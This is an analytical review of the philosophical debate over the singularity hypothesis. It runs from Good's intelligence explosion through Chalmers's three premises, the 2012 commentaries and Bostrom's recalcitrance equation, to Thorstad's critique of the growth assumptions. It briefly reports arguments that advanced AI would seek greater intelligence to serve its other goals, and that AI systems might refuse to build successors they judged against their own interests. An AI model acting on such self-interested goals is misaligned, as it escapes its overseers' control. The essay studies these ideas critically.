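# The singularity hypothesis: the philosophical argument from Chalmers to Thorstad

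## From Good's intelligence explosion to Chalmers's argument, 1965 to 2010

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will undergo rapid, sustained growth in intelligence until they far exceed humans. Its advocates differ on how fast and how far. They expect this growth to come from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement adds to AI's ability to make the next one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defended the hypothesis premise by premise in *The Singularity*, and philosophers have argued over it since. Their dispute is largely about growth. It is easy to grant that a cleverer machine could do useful work on its successor, but much harder to say whether each gain in intelligence would lead to a large enough next gain, and for how long.

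### Good's argument and the speed explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, remarked that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the remark into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine by 2000. He added that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

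This reasoning gives some grounds for expecting a series of better and better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each one will be. If the improvements shrink fast enough, they can continue forever and still add up to very little. The argument for an explosion therefore requires a further premise about the size of the improvements, which Good did not supply.

A separate argument concerns speed, and Chalmers calls its conclusion the "speed explosion". Its first version came from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Computing costs were halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, research would go twice as fast and costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, who would cut costs faster still. He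 put this into two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the starting size set at 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers; and A is a constant chosen so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth of c depends on its square, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. If each year's budget would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, that date is about 11 years away. Cutting the budget to a tenth of that amount less than doubles the wait, to a little over 21 years.

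Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and the assumption he doubted was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He still expected at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years. The optimistic assumption is in the second equation, which implies that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the percentage rate of progress, however much of the easy work is already done. This means that research productivity, the progress obtained from a fixed amount of research effort, never falls.

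Eleven years later the point came up in an exchange on an internet mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that the difficulty did not matter. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that with computers doing the research it would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the fast-running researchers experience them. He concluded that it would reach infinity four years after machines matched human researchers. Replying under the same subject line the next day, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the claim about subjective years needs its own argument. Both objections seem right,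 and the second also applies to Solomonoff's equations.

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. In his terms, a machine that only runs faster does not become more intelligent. He combines the two in an example where a greater-than-human machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four years, so infinitely many generations fit within that time.

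The same example shows the difference between two kinds of growth. If speed stayed constant, a 10% gain would arrive every two years. That is exponential growth: a constant percentage per unit of time, so that doublings take equally long, in this case about 14.5 years. With the speed-up, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate itself rises, doublings get shorter, and the curve heads to infinity at a finite date. (After t years, speed stands at roughly 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, which has no finite value at t = 4.)

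| Generations completed | Intelligence (start = 1) | Years elapsed, speed constant | Years elapsed, speed doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 49 | 107 | 98 | 4, less 0.2 microseconds |

Chalmers grants that the last entry is physically impossible, since its hardware would run more than 500 trillion times faster than the original. But if machines stopped getting faster after twenty generations, at about a million times the starting speed, each further generation would take a minute. Growth would become exponential again, and hundredfold intelligence would still arrive about half an hour later. A fall in the 10% gain, or a steep rise in the subjective years of work needed to achieve it, would damage the argument far more than a cap on speed.

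People use "singularity" for several of these ideas. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and his essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book made it more widely known. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences; a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion or any infinity. He uses the core sense throughout. Yudkowsky gave a stronger version of the same idea in a note on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This comparison supplies a threshold, since the reaction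 dies out if the average is below one.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted an argument explicit enough that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

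1. The equivalence premise: before long, there will be AI.
2. The extension premise: soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. The amplification premise: soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose these generous limits deliberately, since many advocates expected the whole process within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He believed the field lacked the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when someone would find them.

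Every premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. But he admits that the boundary is blurry for resource limits. A shortage of energy might prevent machines from using a capacity, or it might mean that they never had it. He says this does not matter for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether growth will actually happen. If a shortage counts as a defeater, an explosion could fail for lack of resources without contradicting his conclusion.

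Chalmers offers two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour), and such an emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Philosophers have objected to this kind of reasoning on several grounds. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought can do things that no computer program can, Hubert Dreyfus that it does not follow rules in the way programs do, and John Searle and Ned Block that a perfect imitation of the brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a conventional computer program, and that he can measure intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines with superintelligent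 outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. The remaining objection is that the brain relies partly on non-physical processes that no one could reproduce. Chalmers finds little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming probably are extendible. This is in some tension with the first premise, which Chalmers supports largely by appeal to emulation. He responds that emulated brains would greatly help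 the search for an extendible method.

He also says that the step from an extendible method to AI+ follows immediately from the definition. This is a bit too quick, because he sets AI at the level of an average human and AI+ above the most intelligent one, and a method could be easy to improve for a while and then stall between the two. The third premise raises the same question, on a larger scale, of whether small improvements add up.

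### The induction and the proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction, a proof that establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and call one system "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Chalmers then argues as follows:

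- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
- If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is significantly more intelligent than itself.
- If the sequence never stops, it eventually reaches AI++.

The second step contains nearly all the content. Its support is partly definitional, since AIₙ is more intelligent than the system that made it and, absent defeaters, will use whatever capacity it has. The substantive claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything that creator could have made. AI₀ was able to make AI₁, so by this claim AI₁ must be able to make a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, which is AI₂. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃, and so on.

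This claim depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He says it is the most crucial assumption in the argument and that denying it may be an opponent's most promising move.

Whether the machines reach AI++ depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for example 100 times. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. In his own example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ..., which never exceeds about 1.21, so the machines keep improving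 but never get more than about 21% above the starting level. Both sequences begin with a 10% gain, so nobody could tell them apart from the first generation alone.

Returns can also diminish more gently, without any ceiling, and still defeat the argument. If successive generations gained 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any given level, but reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. An opponent therefore needs to show only that the gains decline steadily, not that intelligence has an upper limit near the human level.

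Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that humans can start and that can reproduce itself, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He mentions 100 as a possible number. Even this weaker thesis is demanding. To grow a hundredfold in 100 generations, machines must gain at least 4.7% per generation on average. At 1%, they would need 463 generations.

The induction is also over generations of systems, so it doesn't establish how many years the process takes. Steady 10% gains produce exponential growth in the number of generations, but whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic in calendar time depends on how long each design takes. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

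Chalmers also warns that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. For example, if each score is replaced by 1 plus its base-10 logarithm, the generations that scored 1, 1.1 and 1.21 now score 1, 1.04 and 1.08. The percentage gains shrink at every step, and a machine that was 100 times as intelligent as the starting system is now 3 times as intelligent, although the machines themselves haven't changed. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with intuition for the conclusion to mean what it appears to mean. This probably doesn't settle much, because the proportionality thesis is about percentages. Intuition easily ranks a mouse below a human, but it gives little guidance on what would count as 10% more intelligent.

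### An explosion without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable property, or that a measure that works for humans would also work for machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two particular capacities: a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about for other reasons, such as scientific reasoning. The argument requires that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G, that humans can create systems with more G than they have, and that large enough increases in G bring increases in H. If these conditions hold, then absent defeaters, both G and H will increase explosively.

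The formal version makes the assumption about growth easy to see. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if two conditions hold. First, G′ is greater than G for humans, so that they can build something better than themselves. Second, among the systems that descend from them, whenever a has more G than b,

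G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So if humans create a system with δ times their own G, that system's capacity to create is at least δ times theirs. It can therefore make a successor with at least δ times its own G, and G grows by a factor of δ or more per generation. A hundredfold rise in G takes log 100/log δ generations, which is 49 generations at 10% growth per generation. H need not rise in proportion to G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations at the same rate.

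This version answers the critics who reject general intelligence. It also shows that an explosion in one ability need not be an explosion in everything. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science will increase along with self-amplifying abilities than that the capacity to be happy will, although he adds that good designers might at least become better at creating happy systems. The restatement changes very little about growth itself, because the inequality above is the proportionality thesis applied to G. It has the same problem with rescaling, since it can fail when G is put on the logarithmic scale. Progress on this problem would require a G with a natural unit, which programming ability does not obviously have.

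### Obstacles and verdict

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. Structural obstacles prevent a capacity from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles arise if the capacity that explodes has little connection with anything people care about. Manifestation obstacles, which he also calls defeaters, prevent a system from using a capacity it has.

Chalmers thinks correlation between abilities is an open question, but suspects that enough of them will go together to make an explosion interesting. Turning to structural obstacles, he thinks it unlikely that humans are near the upper limit of possible intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. He also thinks it unlikely that humans fall just short of being able to build something better than themselves. He is not very worried that designers will get stuck at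 a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse, because the space of possible designs offers an enormous number of paths and a designer who sees a promising region some way off can jump to it.

Chalmers says diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he discusses them in only one paragraph. If anything, he expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to bring all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, so that the next increase would be well above 10%. His evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggests that their design capacities differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing of importance. This is the only historical case he offers for the thesis at this point. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, later criticised it as a single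 observation from the earliest days of computing.

As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. This more modest claim is easier to believe, since machines only 21% more intelligent than the first AI+, but running a thousand times faster, would get through a great deal of research. But it requires someone, or something, to keep making the hardware faster, and Hanson's demand for an argument still applies to that step.

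The defeaters worry Chalmers more than any of this. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages. He notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they judged successors to be against their own interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued making better ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back if it came later. When Chalmers raised the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, their consensus was that the American government would not try to stop the research, because stopping would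 only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

Chalmers concludes that there is a prima facie case that a number of interesting cognitive capacities will explode unless some defeater prevents this. A prima facie case is one that stands unless someone gives a good reason against it. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

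## Replies to Chalmers, the "Singularity Hypotheses" volume and Bostrom's equation, 2012 to 2014

Chalmers had advised his opponents to deny that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems, but few did. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published his paper, devoted two issues to commentaries on it. The guest editor, Awret (2012), recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the project at a party during a consciousness conference in Tucson. The contributors included philosophers, AI researchers, an economist and a psychiatrist.

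In his reply, Chalmers sorted 25 of the 26 commentaries by attitude, leaving out one on consciousness. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. The journal had invited many of the contributors, so the numbers are weak evidence of expert opinion in general. It is more informative that only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his argument in detail.

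### McDermott's limit and the superteacher

One of those three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, argued that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because every system in his sequence is ahead of its predecessor by at least a fixed amount δ. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep producing gains of at least δ, and Chalmers accepted that one can question this premise.

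McDermott also objected that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He repeated his view that small differences in design ability lead to much larger differences in the systems designed, and complained that McDermott had not addressed it.

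Chalmers also had a fallback argument: even if machines came close to the best possible algorithms, they could still gain by running faster and in greater numbers. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. This example is very demanding, because even if hundreds of machines shared the work, each would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person. The original project also had to build factories and separate uranium, which takes more than fast thinking.

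The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so ordinary growth would eventually produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Chalmers seems right, because if we ignore how long growth takes, almost any steady improvement would count as an explosion.

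One of the most interesting responses to Chalmers came from outside the journal, when a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley suggested that the argument might apply equally to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that ordinary training could produce a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he expected the limits of the brain to bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can say that AI design is different, since designers can change the machine's "brain". But that reply needs evidence about how design ability grows, which Good's wording doesn't provide for machines any more than it does for teachers.

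Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander came closest, arguing, in Awret's summary, that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander addressed other points.

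### Stating the hypothesis so that it could fail

A second group of writers started from the hypothesis itself. At a computing and philosophy conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked what the singularity hypothesis claims, whether anyone could refute or corroborate it, and what, if anything, is accelerating. Eden, Moor and colleagues edited the resulting book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They put fifteen such questions to the contributors and wanted a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

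"Singularity Hypotheses: An Overview" separates two scenarios. In the first, software improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. In the second, people enhance their own minds, through biology or by running emulations of their brains, until they become posthuman. Intelligence could grow at quite different rates in the two scenarios. A program might be copied and edited within hours, whereas Chalmers had already pointed out that getting better at biological reproduction does not produce more intelligent children.

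According to the editors, all accounts of the technological singularity share two ideas, acceleration and discontinuity. Because something must be accelerating, Thorstad later restated their definition in three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Contributors disagreed about the quantity. Candidates included computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, none of which is intelligence. Evidence that one of these is accelerating is not necessarily evidence that another is.

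The third part also needs its own argument, because growth can accelerate smoothly, and whether it marks a break in history depends on what happens to people along the way. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts that complexity has been growing ever faster since the Big Bang, but sees no reason why the next step should matter more than earlier ones.

### The case for an explosion

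Loosemore and Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, tried to show that nothing obvious would prevent one. An earlier version, Loosemore (2011), sets out the argument in full. It assumes that people have built a system able to work in an AI laboratory and to understand its own design, and it asks whether that system's intelligence would then rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level. The futurist Anders Sandberg had listed seven factors that might limit the speed. The two authors, both AI researchers, combined the first two and answered them all:

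| Possible limit | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working system would attract ample money from companies and rival governments |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster experiments |
| Software complexity | The system could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware demands | Needing a supercomputer would slow only the early stages, until costs fell |
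| Bandwidth | Nerve signals are so slow that speed could rise by several orders of magnitude first |
| Delays from the speed of light | Electronics could probably run a brain-like design 1,000 times faster before these mattered |

They also considered an objection missing from Sandberg's list, that human-level intelligence might need quantum computing. They replied that there is no evidence for this and that such a need would only cause a delay.

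Their answer about experiments matters most, because several of the others rely on faster hardware, and developing hardware takes laboratory work. They argue that research today is clearly short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were also already running as fast as physics allows. They add that companies complain about the cost of staff rather than about how long physical processes take.

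This is a reasonable argument that some speed-up is possible, but it doesn't support a speed-up of 1,000 times. Suppose experiments that nobody can hurry take up 1% of a project's time. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the project would run only 100 times faster. To run 1,000 times faster, it could spend no more than 0.1% of its original time on those experiments. A laboratory could be short of scientists today and still reach this limit soon after thinking became plentiful.

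The authors also define an explosion loosely. They say that even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level would be "an explosion of sorts". That requires growth of only about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years, which is much slower than the growth of computing power in the previous half-century. Such a climb would transform the world, but growth would not have to accelerate, and people would have several decades to respond. Someone could therefore accept this version of the hypothesis while rejecting nearly everything that makes it alarming.

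In a reply printed with the chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned its starting assumption. He argued that people might build an intelligent neural network without understanding how it works, and that the network might not understand itself either. He thought further development was likely, but wrote "Who knows?" about whether it would be explosive. His first point weakens the case for the path the authors describe, but it doesn't rule out every other path, since evolution improved brains without understanding them.

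In their chapter of the same book, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focused on the advantages machines would have over brains. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a brain cannot quickly perform a computation of more than about 100 consecutive steps. A machine could use a warehouse full of hardware. If one AI became 10% better at earning money, its owners could replace the others with copies of it and improve every machine by 10% at once, whereas human education has to start again with each pupil. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect almost any advanced AI to seek greater intelligence because this would help it achieve its other goals, and they expect the pursuit to create a feedback loop.

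These advantages make it quite plausible that machines would overtake people by a wide margin, but they are weaker evidence that the loop would keep accelerating. Copying spreads an improvement only after someone has found it, and the listed advantages don't show whether later improvements would be harder to find than earlier ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that they do not assume AI progress will speed up. They also define intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. By that definition, extra hardware makes a machine more powerful but not more intelligent, so some of the growth that Loosemore and Goertzel describe would not count as growth in intelligence.

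In a footnote to their chapter, they draw on work by Hanson to explain why automation might have a sudden effect. If an AI does some design tasks at superhuman speed, the tasks left to people limit the overall speed. If all tasks take equally long and automated ones take no time, raising the automated share from 50% to 51% increases the speedup from 2 times to 2.04 times. Going from 98% to 99% increases it from 50 times to 100 times, and automating the last 1% removes the limit. Progress could therefore look unremarkable until quite late. A few tasks that are hard to automate could also keep the whole process slow.

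Muehlhauser and Salamon also answered McDermott's attempt to prove that no extendible method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but pointed out that his proof concerns methods that solve *every* problem of a given size in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines greatly outperform people, who cannot solve all those problems either. This answer seems sufficient. In his 2012 comment on their "Intelligence Explosion", Hanson mostly did not dispute the growth argument, and argued instead that their fears about AI are a case of the conflicts between generations that any rapid change produces.

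### Curves that flatten

The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations of technological trends. Modis holds that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, the simplest of which is the logistic function

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. While X is small, the curve looks exponential. It is steepest halfway up, and then it flattens.

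Modis tried to estimate how much growth remains when a trend first looks explosive. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it is clearly below the matching exponential, by about 15%, and can still grow about sevenfold. In American oil production, he placed the moment of dramatic growth in the early 1930s, at 7% of the ceiling, which left room for about 14-fold growth. If machine intelligence followed this pattern, it would never approach the 100-fold or 1,000-fold growth that Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind.

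Modis constrained his curve for the number of transistors on a chip to level off by the late 2020s, so the fit is not independent evidence that the number will level off. His method can also easily produce wrong forecasts. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he thought it would grow again later. By the early 2020s most people there were online.

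In his printed reply to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could go no further, then turned to transistors and integrated circuits. He therefore measures calculations per second per dollar, which had grown at least exponentially for more than a century. Software had improved too. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold gain, a factor of roughly 1,000 came from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

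Modis had anticipated the first point, and argued that a series of S-curves has an overall S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a final limit, but puts it trillions of times above the computers of 2012. In his short reply, Vinge asks the more useful question of how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far, because a ceiling matters only if it is below that level. Kurzweil's evidence, however, is mostly about what human engineers achieved, and we cannot tell from a growing industry's long series of successes how much each unit of effort produced.

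Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti made a related case in the same volume. They rejected the usual philosophical objections to human-like AI, but argued from the recent history of AI and neuroscience that progress was slowing down. In a printed reply, Yudkowsky answered that diminishing returns are easy to postulate but hard to fit to history. Evolution took far less time to get from Australopithecus to humans than from the first brains to Australopithecus, under what he took to be roughly constant selection pressure. He argued that to prevent an explosion, returns would have to drop sharply just beyond the human level, just when machines began to improve their own designs.

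Yudkowsky's evidence counts against the idea that intelligence generally gets harder to improve as it increases. But it concerns natural selection, which made blind changes to brains, and an engineer may run out of easy improvements in a different order. His conclusion is also too strong, because a gradual fall in returns, not just a sharp drop, can keep growth slow. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 1.0006 others. The number of neutrons doubles after about 1,155 generations, which pass very quickly. If a generation of AI took a month, one doubling at the same multiplication factor would take 96 years.

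In the harshest reply, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that belief in the singularity rests on faith, with neither rational argument nor empirical evidence to support it. This is unfair to Chalmers, whose premises people can examine and reject. The charge is more accurate about the size of successive gains, for which he had offered little beyond the example of Turing.

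### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the dispute a simple mathematical form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement requires. The equation predicts nothing without assumptions about how both quantities change, but it separates two questions that earlier authors had often treated as one. A more intelligent machine can contribute more effort, but improvements can still become harder to find.

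Suppose that the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = kI². The solution is I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), where I₀ is the starting level. This growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at t = 1/(kI₀).

Bostrom's example begins with a period in which people do the work. He supposes that a roughly constant effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. As he puts it, in a passage quoted in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, this "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". If outside effort is 1, then dI/dt = kI, with k = ln 2/18 per month. Now let the system join in, contributing effort equal to its own intelligence and starting at I = 1, so that it initially matches the outside effort. Total effort becomes 1 + I,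 and the equation becomes

dI/dt = kI(1 + I).

Its solution satisfies I/(1 + I) = ½e^(kt). Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, when e^(kt) = 4/3. It grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, when e^(kt) = 2. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity means only that the assumptions must fail before that date.

Nearly all the drama comes from the falling recalcitrance. The next table keeps the same effort, 1 + I, and the same initial rate of growth, but changes how recalcitrance behaves:

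| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 17.97 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In all three cases the machine contributes more and more to its own improvement, which is the feedback loop Good described. Over the first doubling, the fastest and slowest cases differ by eight months. The historical premise behind the fast case is therefore important. Thorstad later disputed it, arguing that design effort had been increasing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*.

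Bostrom also gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once machines come near the human level. One missing idea might hold a project back for years, and finding it could carry the system from below human ability to far above it. People may also misjudge differences in intelligence, since the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to us but might be small on a scale that includes all possible minds. A system that learned to read well could quickly absorb much of what people have written. And if its software worked before its owners had bought much hardware for it, they could expand it by spending more. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made a similar point about cheap computers being available before the right program was written.

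Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting decades or centuries was less likely than one lasting between minutes and a few years. His reasons support the possibility of a large jump, but that jump could end quickly. A machine can read the existing libraries only once, and after its owners have bought the available computers, they must wait for factories to make more. Finding the missing idea would also help only once. To show that recalcitrance keeps falling as intelligence rises, Bostrom would need a reason to expect more such opportunities, each easier to exploit than the last.

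## Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions, 2022 to 2024

The philosopher David Thorstad focused on the size of the gains in machine intelligence after AI nears the human level, which most of the debate had treated as a side issue. He published his argument first as a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in November 2022 and then in revised form in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Earlier critics had usually attacked the idea of general intelligence or denied that AI would reach the human level soon. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense, that machines can have it, and that they may come close to the human level. He doubts only that their intelligence would then grow as the singularity hypothesis requires.

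### The version he attacks

Thorstad fills in the three-part definition from the *Singularity Hypotheses* volume. The quantity is general intelligence, its growth is exponential or hyperbolic, and the growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate. He considers even exponential growth too slow in many cases. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it would take 20. He says that most authors therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind. (There are also curves in between, faster than exponential but never reaching infinity at a finite date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out.)

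Thorstad puts most weight on the claim that fast growth would be sustained. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and world population is now about eight billion. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to show that fast growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, which is much harder than showing that it could begin.

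In the 2022 abstract, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis until better evidence appeared. In the published version, he called the assumptions "undersupported" and recommended "low" credence. This is a weaker claim, because undersupported assumptions might still be true, whereas calling them implausible suggests they are probably false. His arguments seem to us to support the weaker claim considerably better.

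### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and such a claim needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. But the prior depends on which cases of growth are used for comparison. Most fast growth levels off, which favours Thorstad. A commenter on a forum *Summary* of the paper pointed instead to David Roodman's work on the world economy, which suggests that growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the long run, so continued hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. That is a fair point, although population also followed such a curve for a time and then departed from it.

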